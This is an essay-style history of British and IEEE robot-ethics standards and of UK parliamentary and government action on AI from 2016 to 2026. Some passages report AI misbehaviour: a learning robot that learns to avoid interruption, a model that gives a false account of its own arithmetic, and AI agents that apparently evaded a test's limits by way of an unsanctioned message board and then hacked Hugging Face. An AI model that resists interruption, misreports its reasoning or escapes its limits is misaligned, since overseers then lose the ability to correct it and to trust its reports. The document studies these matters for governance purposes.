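Lawrence also warned, at the end of his review, that images of Armageddon distract from problems that already exist. The year before, in The Guardian's *How to Prevent Creeping Artificial Intelligence Becoming Creepy* (2015), he had described software that uses people's past behaviour to predict what they will do next. It already ranked their Facebook posts and chose their advertisements, and they seldom noticed. In 2017 he called this "System Zero". Psychologists often divide thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and he feared that machines would influence people beneath both, without their knowledge.

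He thought that governments could control this by changing the rules on personal data, because the new systems depended on data. He was much less hopeful about regulating superintelligence in advance. In 1865 Jules Verne correctly predicted that Americans would be first to the moon, but he had them travel in a shell fired from an enormous gun. Detailed regulations based on his version would have covered the wrong machine. The example is a fair warning against precise plans, though it has less force against Shanahan, who wanted research into several possible kinds of AI because nobody knew which would arrive.

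After the review, Lawrence spent three years as a director of machine learning at Amazon and then became the first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge. He continued to think that something would always separate people from machines. In the summary of his talk *Narrowing the Intelligence Gap*, Lawrence (2019) described one difference between natural and artificial intelligence that "may never be overcome". His book *The Atomic Human* (2024) takes its title from the Greek idea of an atom as something that cannot be cut. Lawrence imagines slicing away each human ability that a machine can take over, and asks what remains. His answer is our vulnerability and limitations, including the bottleneck, because they are why people need and trust one another.

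He also rejects the idea of AGI, which he discussed in his interview with Koetsier, in *AGI*. In talks he has compared it to an "artificial general vehicle". He argues that no vehicle is best for every journey, since his folding bicycle, for example, can't fly him to America. No single design will be best at everything, but people aren't either, and we still call their intelligence general. A traveller with a bicycle, a car and a plane ticket can get almost anywhere, and an AI model can likewise use a calculator, a search engine or a specialised program when it needs one.

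The argument of *The Atomic Human* is more robust than the one about AGI because it does not depend on what machines will be unable to do. People may still want a human judge, nurse or friend even if a machine performs better. That gives them a reason to keep people in such jobs, but it does not ensure that they will remain able to choose. In *Use or be used*, a lecture at Oxford in May 2023, Lawrence argued that people who hand decisions to machines they do not understand lose control over their destiny. He was not talking about superintelligence, and on his account the loss could happen without it.

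## Standards for ethical robots, 2016 to 2026

Lawrence warned in 2023 against handing decisions to machines that people do not understand. Alan Winfield had worked on the same concern for years, and his remedy was to write standards, the agreed technical documents engineers follow when making things. A great many standards exist, and Winfield notes in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* that manual and electric toothbrushes each have their own international standard.

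He explained how such documents could govern robots in his statement to a British Academy debate in early 2017, which Robohub printed. He said that ethical principles underpin standards, and that standards should in turn underpin regulation because they need to be enforced. He used aviation as his model: people trust airliners because regulators set strict rules and investigators find out why crashes happen, and he wanted the same for driverless cars. He dismissed an out-of-control superintelligence as a fantasy that might make interesting conversation in a pub. Robots had to be safe for the same reason as washing machines, he said, and that called for "good old fashioned (and rather dull) safety engineering".

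By then Alan Winfield had helped to write the Principles of Robotics and the first British standard on robot ethics, and he was leading work on an international standard for transparency. Regulation, the last part of his scheme, had mostly yet to come.

### BS 8611 and ethical risk assessment

The British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body, published BS 8611 in April 2016 as a guide to the ethical design and application of robots. According to BSI, the drafters included manufacturers, engineers, academics, safety experts, ethicists and philosophers. Joanna Bryson sat in on two or three meetings before she left Britain on sabbatical. In April, Bryson (2016) wrote on her blog that the Principles of Robotics had heavily influenced the standard, and gave the standard's warnings about deception and human-seeming machines as examples.

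A safety engineer assessing a circular saw lists the ways it could hurt someone, judges how likely and serious each one is, and changes the design to reduce the danger. Ethical risk assessment extends this procedure to harms such as deception, dependency or loss of privacy. The drafters defined an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

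These definitions are very broad. Loss of employment counts as a hazard, for example, though a designer whose robot will replace ten people can do little about that except not build it.

Most of the practical advice is in a table of 20 hazards, which the drafters sorted into four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. A designer who follows the guide works through these steps:

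1. List the people and animals that the robot will affect, and the hazards it poses to them.
2. Judge the risk from each hazard, in words or in numbers.
3. Change the design until each risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and add safeguards where design changes are not enough.
4. Check the result, for instance by trying the robot with users, verifying its software or consulting experts.

A trade article, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), reproduces one row of the standard's table. The hazard is that a robot trusts a human when it should not, and the risk is that someone malicious or incompetent controls it. A care robot that unlocked the front door for any caller would have this fault. The drafters recommended giving the robot a model of appropriate human control and ensuring that it can reach a safe state. They suggested checking these measures through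 software verification and expert guidance.

As a general rule, a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a person doing the same thing. This is a sensible test for a single robot, but it can mislead when there are many. Suppose a human carer and a care robot each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a patient's secrets in any year. Among 10,000 human carers, about ten will leak something each year. If 10,000 robots run the same software and the risk comes from a flaw in it, none of them will leak in most years, but about once in a thousand years they will all leak together. The robots still average ten leaks a year, so they pass the test, but the year they fail has a thousand times as many leaks as a normal year with human carers.

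The drafters also discussed fitting a robot with a separate system to monitor the ethical outcomes of its actions, which resembles Winfield's consequence engine. Winfield came to doubt whether such components were wise. In a February 2018 blog post, he described how his colleague Dieter Vanderelst had taken a robot that helped a stand-in for a human and made it competitive or aggressive by changing how it calculated a single value. A hacker might do the same to a fleet of driverless cars, so Winfield now thought it might be better to leave explicit ethical rules out of them, though he still wanted their designers to assess the ethical risks.

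### The robot teddy bear

To show how an assessment works, Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, applied the method to an imaginary toy. Katie Winkle was a colleague of Winfield's at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and they borrowed the idea from the robot bear in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* Their bear recognises its owner's face, tells stories, answers questions through an online chatbot, and shuffles and crawls about. Its eyes are cameras, and parents can use it as a child minder by watching, listening and speaking through it from elsewhere. Four of the hazards they found were these:

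| Hazard | What could happen | Likelihood | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | The chatbot avoids language that suggests feelings |
| Too much trust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | The bear signals when child-minder mode is on, and parents speak in their own voices |
| Too much trust by the parents | They come to rely on the bear as a child minder | High | Remove the child-minder function |
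| No record of events | Nobody can find out how an accident happened | High | Build in a secure data recorder |

The child's misplaced trust can hurt her in two ways. She might tell the bear a secret while her parents are listening. Or she might want them to hear something she is too embarrassed to say to their faces, and tell the bear when it is working on its own and nobody is listening. The proposed signals would help with both, but the parents' misplaced trust was so serious that Winfield and Winkle recommended removing the child-minder function, which would also solve the child's problem.

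This is the most impressive result in the case study, because it shows that an assessment can get a feature removed, not just a warning label added. But the bear had no real manufacturer. Many parents would pay for a toy that looks after their child, and a company that left the feature out might lose them to a competitor that kept it.

Winfield and Winkle acknowledged that the method depends on the assessors' imagination and that there is no agreed way to measure something like excessive trust, so they advised designers to involve a wide range of users and consult psychologists. They also identified hazards that BS 8611 had missed, including weak security, a lack of data logs, non-recyclable materials, and the "uncanny valley", the fear people may feel towards something almost lifelike.

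### The 2023 edition and machines without bodies

BSI revised the guide after new types of robot appeared, with new hazards. It published a draft for comment in October 2022 and the second edition on 27 March 2023, when it withdrew the first. BSI updated the table of hazards, the clause of ethical guidelines and the clause on checking the results (BSI, 2023). The new edition also covers a robot's whole lifecycle. BSI cautioned in its proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, that the suggested remedies might not be sufficient in every situation.

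The guide was still about robots. The foreword to the first edition had acknowledged that the guide did not cover "non-embodied autonomous systems", meaning software without a body. By March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, this was the kind of AI most people were talking about.

In his 2025 talk in Swindon, Winfield described a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after reportedly becoming dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. The chatbot had engaged him in seemingly romantic conversations, which allegedly worsened his mental health. BS 8611 had listed both addiction and deception as hazards, and in 2020 Winfield and Winkle had worked out what each might mean for a child with a talking toy. The roboticists had therefore foreseen the danger well, but the standard was voluntary and did not cover chatbots. Bostrom's remark that the danger of AI lies in the machine's mind rather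 than its body turned out to apply to ordinary harms too.

### The IEEE initiative and transparency

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is an international professional body whose standards association produced the WiFi standard. In April 2016 the association launched a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. It published the first version of the initiative's main report, *Ethically Aligned Design*, that December and a second version a year later. More than 1,000 volunteers in thirteen committees worked on the report, which sets out over 100 ethical issues with recommendations. Winfield co-chaired the committee on general principles.

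Each committee also had to propose new standards. Winfield led the working group on one of them, P7001, which is based on the principle that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. The IEEE published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021. Unlike BS 8611, it covers software, such as chatbots and programs that recommend loans, as well as robots.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain how the group turned a vague virtue into something an assessor can test. Louise Dennis, who had answered Hawking with her work on proofs, was one of the co-authors. They identified five groups of people who need to understand a system, each for a different reason: its users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group they defined levels of transparency, with 0 for none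 and 5 for the highest achievable. The levels for accident investigators, as they apply to robots, are the easiest to follow:

| Level | What the makers must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records and replays the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, users' commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A log that follows an existing standard and also records high-level decisions |
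| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

After its designers added a recorder, the robot bear reached level 2 for investigators. It announces that it is a robot when someone switches it on, which was enough only for level 1 for the public.

Winfield and his co-authors also imagined a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and set its transparency target for investigators at level 3. They judged level 4 unnecessary because the cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn. They recommended that designers use an ethical risk assessment to decide how much transparency a product needs.

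The standard's minimum for compliance is very low. A system only has to reach level 1 for one group, and for users level 1 is a manual explaining how the robot will behave. Winfield and his co-authors warned that a bare claim of compliance would therefore be misleading, and wanted companies to state the level reached for every group.

At level 3 for users, a robot must be able to answer the question "why did you just do that?" Most robots could not do this in 2021, but any leading language model of 2026 will answer fluently. A fluent answer is not enough, because the standard defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of a decision. For example, when Anthropic's researchers asked a model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as taught in schools, although it had used a different method. A system like this could appear to reach level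 3 while giving its users false explanations of its decisions.

### The ethical black box

Investigators at the higher levels need a recorder like an aircraft's. Noel Sharkey told The Guardian in 2016 (*Do no harm, don't discriminate*) that robots needed a black box "that can be opened and examined". The following year Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka published a detailed case for an "ethical black box". In *What's the worst that could happen?* (2019), Winfield argued that the law should require one in every robot and in some AI systems.

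He illustrated the need with the example of a grandmother who lives at home with a care robot. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor while the robot wanders aimlessly, although it should have called for help. She recovers, but the bruises on her legs suggest that the robot ran into her. Without a record, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn whether the robot caused the fall, and the manufacturer might not know.

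Such accidents may already be more common than anyone realises. A robot at a Ford casting plant killed Robert Williams in January 1979, probably the first death of its kind, and a US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2015, mostly involving industrial machines. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) could say much less about robots that mix with the public. They knew about a security robot bruising a child's leg in a shopping mall only because a national newspaper had reported it.

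In 2022 the group published a draft specification that anyone may use for free, whereas BS 8611 had cost non-members of BSI £158 a copy. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) specifies that the recorder takes data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it cannot affect what the robot does. The recorder overwrites its oldest records when its memory is full. It must store the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot, which puts the last of the Principles of Robotics into practice.

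The rest of the specification is looser. Apart from the time and some bookkeeping, all data about the robot's behaviour is optional, including its decisions and the reasons for them, which investigators would most want to see. The draft also provides for a checksum, a number calculated from each record so that investigators can detect damage. But the method is non-cryptographic, so anyone able to alter a record, including the manufacturer, could calculate a new checksum to match. A later draft could easily correct these faults.

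The specification came out of RoboTIPS, a five-year project that Jirotka led from 2019, funded by the research council that had published the Principles of Robotics. The researchers planned to test the recorder in three staged accidents, involving a care robot, a toy and a driverless car. Volunteers would play the victims, witnesses and investigators, because an investigation depends as much on interviews and judgement as on data. In February 2025 Winfield and his Oxford colleague Pericle Salvini presented the work on accident investigation at a conference in Paris.

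Air accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to other bodies, so pilots and engineers can speak openly. The roboticists wanted to copy this, but they also wanted the recorder to identify a responsible person, and IEEE 7001 lists lawyers among those who should benefit from transparency. If a log can be used in court, a company has a reason to record as little as possible, and it could do so by leaving the optional fields blank.

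### Whether Hawking's warnings made a difference

Hawking's warnings cannot have started the work on BS 8611, since Winfield joined the BSI group in about 2011, before Hawking gave them. UWE Bristol's *Robot ethics to ethical robots* credits the Principles of Robotics with prompting the group's formation. UWE wrote it for a national assessment of research, so it had an interest in claiming influence for Winfield, but Bryson's account also supports this.

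Hawking's warnings might still have sped up the group's work. Judging by its reference number, 15/30320088, BSI's draft for public comment dates from 2015, soon after the BBC interview. However, four years is not an unusual time for a volunteer committee to produce a draft, and nobody involved is on record as saying that Hawking made them go faster.

The text also shows little sign of Hawking's influence. The draft and the published guide have the same eight clauses, and only the heading on system design changed, with "requirements" becoming "recommendations". That made the guide milder, which would be surprising if talk of human extinction had alarmed the committee.

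Hawking may have helped to publicise BSI's guide to robot ethics. When the guide attracted press attention in September 2016, Dan Palmer of BSI told Digital Trends that the subject was "an area of big public debate right now" (*Forget Asimov's Three Laws, the U.K. issues official ethics guidance on robots*). Hawking had contributed to that debate, though Palmer's own example was robots that care for people. Journalists had also written about killer robots in 2009 without any help from Hawking.

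The case that Hawking influenced the IEEE is stronger. Its initiative began fifteen months after the open letter that he and Murray Shanahan signed, and one of its thirteen committees dealt with the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The engineers who set up that committee in 2016 had surely noticed the debate of the previous two years. But Bostrom's book, the open letter and rapid advances in AI all contributed to that debate, and Hawking's influence cannot be separated from theirs.

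The two sides agreed on some things. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter, published 23 principles for AI. One is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, which is nearly the same as the principle behind IEEE 7001. Another is that designers should be able to ensure that a highly autonomous system's goals match human values throughout its operation, but neither BS 8611 nor IEEE 7001 offers a way to do that.

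### What the standards say about loss of control

BS 8611 came closest to the subject of superintelligence in its advice on robots that learn. The Guardian quoted its warning that machines "might develop new or amended action plans" with unforeseen consequences. Two robots that leave the factory identical may learn different things, so BS 8611 recommended that designers and operators be able to identify which ones have changed. This is good advice for cleaning robots, which their owner can reset. It helps less with controlling a superintelligence, because knowing that a machine has changed is of little use if the machine can stop people from changing it back.

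The group behind IEEE 7001 considered likely advances in the near and medium term but deliberately left out artificial general intelligence and machine consciousness, and said that the standard could be updated when necessary. This was reasonable, because an assessor has to be able to test for every level and nobody had built such machines. But the process was slow, since the IEEE accepted the proposal in 2017 and published the standard in 2021, and AI now changes a great deal in four years.

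The IEEE's committee on superintelligence produced recommendations but apparently no standard. Winfield's list of the fourteen standards under way by early 2019 includes ones on data privacy, facial analysis and the trustworthiness of news sources. P7009, on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, is the closest to Hawking's concern.

The ethical black box may be more useful to people who fear superintelligence than its inventors intended. A recorder cannot prevent a catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to read it after the worst kind. But Winfield wanted investigators to study near misses too, as airlines do. An AI agent getting into a computer system its developers never meant it to enter is a near miss, and a full log would help the developers see how it happened. The log would need to be out of the agent's reach and record the agent's actions as well as its own account of them.

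### Voluntary standards and the law

BS 8611 and IEEE 7001 are voluntary, like most standards, including the one for WiFi. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems*, use WiFi to show that companies often adopt voluntary standards out of self-interest. A laptop that could not connect to other people's networks would not sell. The example suits ethics badly, because a toy that persuades a child it loves her still works, and may sell better than one that doesn't deceive her.

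Winfield hoped that voluntary standards would acquire force in other ways. Regulators could require them before licensing a product, governments could require them when buying, and professional bodies could press their members to use them. Companies might also use them to attract ethical customers. But the foreword to the first edition of BS 8611 ruled out claims of compliance because the document is only guidance. A toymaker, for example, could not put the standard's number on the box. The IEEE has gone further with a certification programme called CertifAIEd, whose criteria cover transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, according to its *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

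There is little evidence that companies use the standards. UWE's document, which covers the years to 2020, reports that UNI Global Union, a federation of over 650 trade unions, included the black box in its ten principles for ethical AI. It also mentions that a robotics firm, Sastra, cited the IEEE initiative, but it names no product designed using BS 8611. Researchers still discuss the guide. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) calls it one of the first standards on the ethics of robotics. But the entry *BS 8611:2016* in AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of AI standards, was last updated in July 2024 and describes an edition that BSI had withdrawn sixteen months earlier.

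Winfield was disappointed too. In May 2019 he wrote that at least 22 sets of ethical principles for AI had appeared since the start of 2017, some of them from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Intel. He added that it was hard to find any evidence that the principles had changed how those companies behaved.

The European Union has since provided some of the legal force he had asked for. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or medical devices, to assess risks, build in automatic logs and allow for human oversight. The Act also requires companies to ensure people know when they are dealing with a machine, much as the Principles of Robotics had recommended thirteen years earlier. A company that follows European standards written for the Act is presumed to have met the corresponding duties. BS 8611 and IEEE 7001 do not have this status.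 The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing the standards that do. BSI still belongs to both, so British experts can contribute although Britain has left the EU.

Britain has no equivalent act, and its companies mostly choose their own standards. One option is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, which BSI has adopted as a British standard. It covers software as well as robots, and an auditor can certify a company against it. But it deals with how a company runs its AI work, so it gives a toymaker less specific help than BS 8611 in deciding whether a toy bear should say "I like you".

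Europe's rules eventually addressed loss of control, but through general-purpose AI rather than robotics. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must assess the risk that people will lose control of them, along with the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires all developers of these models to assess serious risks.

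## What Parliament and government took up, 2016 to 2026

Britain has no law like the European one that obliges AI companies to assess serious risks from their models, although MPs took evidence on the risk of losing control of AI as early as 2016. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs who scrutinise the government's handling of science, had asked ministers for a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy, but they could not produce one. The committee opened an inquiry in March 2016, collected 67 written submissions and questioned twelve witnesses.

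### The hearing of 24 May 2016

Nicola Blackwood, chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, opened the first hearing with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Four senior scientists replied, and their answers are transcribed in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). Nick Jennings, who sat on the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said that narrow AI was already in everyday use but that general AI was "an extremely long way away". The MP Graham Stringer apologised for his question before asking whether AI could get out of control like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Jennings answered that nobody in the room would be troubled by that in their lifetime. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, worried that science fiction would distract MPs from jobs and growth.

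A few minutes earlier, another MP, Jim Dowd, had asked how anyone could check a system that goes on learning, and Jennings's answer described the problem underlying Stringer's question well. He said that engineers can prove certain things about fixed software if they invest in the tools, as Louise Dennis's group had done for a search-and-rescue robot's decisions. But he said that, in general, "we do not really know how to do" this for systems that adapt. He treated this as a topic for basic research and Skynet as a fantasy. If adaptive systems became very capable before anyone had done that research, however, people would have no reliable way of knowing what the systems would do.

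Philip Nelson, who chaired the research councils' joint body, told Stringer that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away". His answer, like the Principles of Robotics, assumes that regulators will still be able to enforce their rules. Dowd then asked whether engineers could build in something like Asimov's laws. Nelson replied that his own council, the EPSRC, had replaced them with five other principles, but he was reluctant to try to recite them. He also believed a British standard on robotics had recently come out, but confessed he did not know it well. This was BS 8611, then a month old. Parliament heard about both documents but little of what they contained.

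The committee then heard from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and from Richard Moyes of Article 36, who spoke mainly about human control of weapons. Cotton-Barratt said that in surveys the average AI expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by sometime between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He allowed that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists about it. Even so, the figures cast doubt on Jennings's assurance. An MP aged 50 could expect to live until about 2050, by which time the average expert thought human-level AI more likely than not. Human-level AI would not necessarily get out of control, but MPs could not safely leave the question to their grandchildren.

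Cotton-Barratt wanted legislators to ask, whenever they made rules for the machines of the next few years, whether the rules would still work if the machines became much more capable. For example, a rule that a doctor must check every diagnosis protects patients if a program makes ten diagnoses a day, but protects them much less if it makes ten thousand. He did not ask for a law on superintelligence. He thought it too early for definitive answers and told legislators not to attempt them.

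He said it is usually better to wait until a machine has been built before studying its safety, because the work is easier then. He wanted AI safety research to start early only because AI's effects might be so extreme.

### The Warnock model

Cotton-Barratt's institute submitted written evidence jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford policy group. They asked for a "Warnock-style" commission. In 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born, the government had asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into the ethics of the technique. Her committee recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on human embryo research in 1984, and Parliament enacted both in 1990.

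Jennings recommended the same model to the committee. He contrasted it with the handling of genetically modified crops, where he thought scientists had consulted the public too late. Although he dismissed Skynet, he therefore wanted the same kind of body as the institutes most worried about superintelligence. The model's drawback is that it is slow, as the law came twelve years after the first IVF birth.

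The roboticists asked for more immediate things. Alan Winfield wrote that investigators must be able to inspect the logic behind a decision that turns out to be disastrously wrong, citing his usual example of aviation. Tony Prescott expected algorithms to replace human decision-makers in many areas. He thought the effects on work would take several decades, "allowing time to adapt", but programmers have had only about one decade to adapt.

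### The October report and its commission

*Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, quoted the warning by Hawking and his co-authors that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be our worst mistake ever. The quotation appeared in a paragraph about whether and when general AI might arrive, and the committee took no side. The ethical issues it listed at the end were verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. Most of these come from the roboticists' agenda, although verification matters to both camps.

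The committee came closest to discussing superintelligence when it mentioned a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with Oxford academics, one of whom was Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute. A machine that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being interrupted. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors, but its owner carries it in whenever it rains. The robot learns that trips outside often bring no reward, so it stays indoors even on dry days. Armstrong and his DeepMind colleague worked out how to adjust the learning so that interruptions do not affect what the robot comes to prefer. This helps with a robot that learns by trial and error, but Bostrom's paperclip maker is a harder case because it would foresee the effect of being switched off without having experienced it.

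The MPs illustrated the problem of transparency with a move in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that was so odd that commentators thought the program had malfunctioned. AlphaGo won the game, and nobody could fully explain why it had played the move. The lack of an explanation does not matter in a board game, but a patient may want to know the reasons for a treatment.

The committee decided it was too soon for regulations covering the whole field. Buckingham had warned against too much red tape at the wrong time, and the trade body techUK feared that early legislation would stifle innovation. The Law Society had pointed out that, without legislation, courts can apply legal principles only after something has gone wrong. As a compromise, MPs proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission, which would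 include lawyers, philosophers, engineers and members of the public, would draw up principles and advise ministers on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress.

That last task would have given the risk institutes much of what they wanted, because a commission with this remit could have recommended stopping some research. The government replied in January 2017 but did not set up the commission. If it had, the members would have had more than five years to prepare before ChatGPT launched.

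### The Lords committee of 2018

The House of Lords appointed its own committee on AI in June 2017, under the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones. The committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018, a month after Hawking died. The peers wrote that many of the hopes and fears about AI were out of step with reality. They considered superintelligent machines but judged the real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing", including prejudiced algorithms, the control of data by a few large companies and the loss of jobs.

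Their reason was that the AI people met in real life was nothing like the AI in films, and that the public and politicians needed to understand real AI. Winfield had been saying this since the killer-robot headline of 2009. It was an accurate description of AI in 2018 but a weaker guide to the future, because the dullness of today's machines is little evidence about what machines will be like in ten years.

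Noel Sharkey warned in evidence that terrorists might acquire crude copies of autonomous weapons. The peers agreed with campaigners that the Ministry of Defence's definition of such weapons differed from those of other governments. They also proposed five principles for an AI code, including one that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. This is stricter than the Principles of Robotics, which made an exception for national security, and it would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a drone. But the code would have been voluntary, and the peers thought general AI regulation would be inappropriate at that stage.

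The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Office for AI and the AI Council started work around this time. Ministers had already announced plans for them in 2017, so the peers were not responsible for their creation. The three bodies advised ministers and coordinated policy, but they could not give orders to companies. By early 2024 the government had wound up, absorbed or renamed all three.

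Parliament did legislate on one kind of robot, the self-driving car. In 2016 the Commons committee had noted a proposal to extend compulsory motor insurance to these cars, and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 made that extension. The insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company answerable for how each authorised car drives, provides for inspectors who investigate accidents without assigning blame, and requires these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The safety requirement meets Dowd's 2016 objection that it was not enough for a mediocre driver to replace a bad one.

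This is very close to the aviation model that Winfield and Nelson recommended, and to the last of the Principles of Robotics, that people should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot. The 2024 Act followed a long review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on law reform, so it is better evidence that the roboticists' ideas were widely shared than that ministers got them from Winfield.

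### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the government kept to its 2018 approach in a white paper that proposed no new law on AI. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a right to challenge decisions. That May, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met three of them.

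On 1 and 2 November 2023, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked as codebreakers. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but governments had not jointly acknowledged this risk before.

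Rough (2026) records in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, that for the summit the government interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition covers both a biased hiring program and a toy bear that deceives a child. But the summit's organisers concentrated on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, and especially on misuse and loss of control. Rough notes that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

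At the summit Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce he had set up earlier that year. Its staff test new models for dangerous abilities. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors had complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes studied the problem seriously, and nine years later the British government was paying people to study it. Hawking's warnings may have helped make the subject respectable, but ministers ignored them for most of that time and acted only after ChatGPT was released and AI companies had begun to talk about extinction.

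Companies let the institute test their models voluntarily. This suited both sides in 2023, since the government got expertise without conflict and the companies got a respected tester without legal duties. But the institute had no power to stop a company from releasing a model, even if it found a danger.

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore no longer covered the harms that the peers had stressed in 2018. In the same month Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of a follow-up summit in Paris.

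### Neil Lawrence and the objection to "AI safety"

The change of 2023 quickly drew criticism in Parliament. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was then holding an inquiry into large language models, with Neil Lawrence among its witnesses. In his review of Bostrom, Lawrence had complained that images of Armageddon distract from present problems. The committee reached a similar view in February 2024, concluding that the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow idea of AI safety and that fears for human existence were exaggerated. It wanted ministers to pay more attention to opportunities, competition and nearer risks.

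The peers were right that attention is limited. A government that employs its best technical staff to test for bioweapons has fewer people to look at copyright or fraud. But the peers also called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models, and thought it naive to rely on the voluntary commitments of a few firms. Although the committee accused the ministers who had organised the summit of worrying too much about AI safety, it asked for a tougher law than they did.

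### The bill that did not arrive

Several people tried to turn these concerns into legislation, including Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, who introduced a private member's bill in November 2023. Such bills come from members who are not ministers, and they seldom become law. His would have created an AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators. In *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (2025), Holmes argued that Britain urgently needed an approach that put humans in charge, and that AI was already affecting people who did not know it was being used. He reintroduced the bill in 2025, and it has not become law.

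Labour won the general election of July 2024 with a promise to regulate the most powerful AI models. In that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, ministers said they would seek to place requirements on the companies developing them. According to *AI*, the campaign group Glitch's account of the bill's progress, the 2026 speech contained no AI bill. Ministers offered a Regulating for Growth Bill instead.

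The delayed bill would have pleased few of the people who worried about present harms. A witness to a parliamentary inquiry into AI and human rights complained that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT. MPs had thought future models too distant to legislate for in 2016, but by 2025 ministers planned to legislate only for those models. They did not go on to do so.

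By 2026, superintelligence was a respectable subject in Westminster. Peers debated it that January. In February, at the last hearing of the human rights inquiry, members questioned the AI minister and executives from Meta and Microsoft about existential risk, misinformation and child safety, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

### The committees of autumn 2026

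In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules there were for reporting such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

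Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds a good deal of AI research. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Few people understand frontier AI, and most of them work for the companies, so any government that relies on goodwill will face this problem repeatedly.

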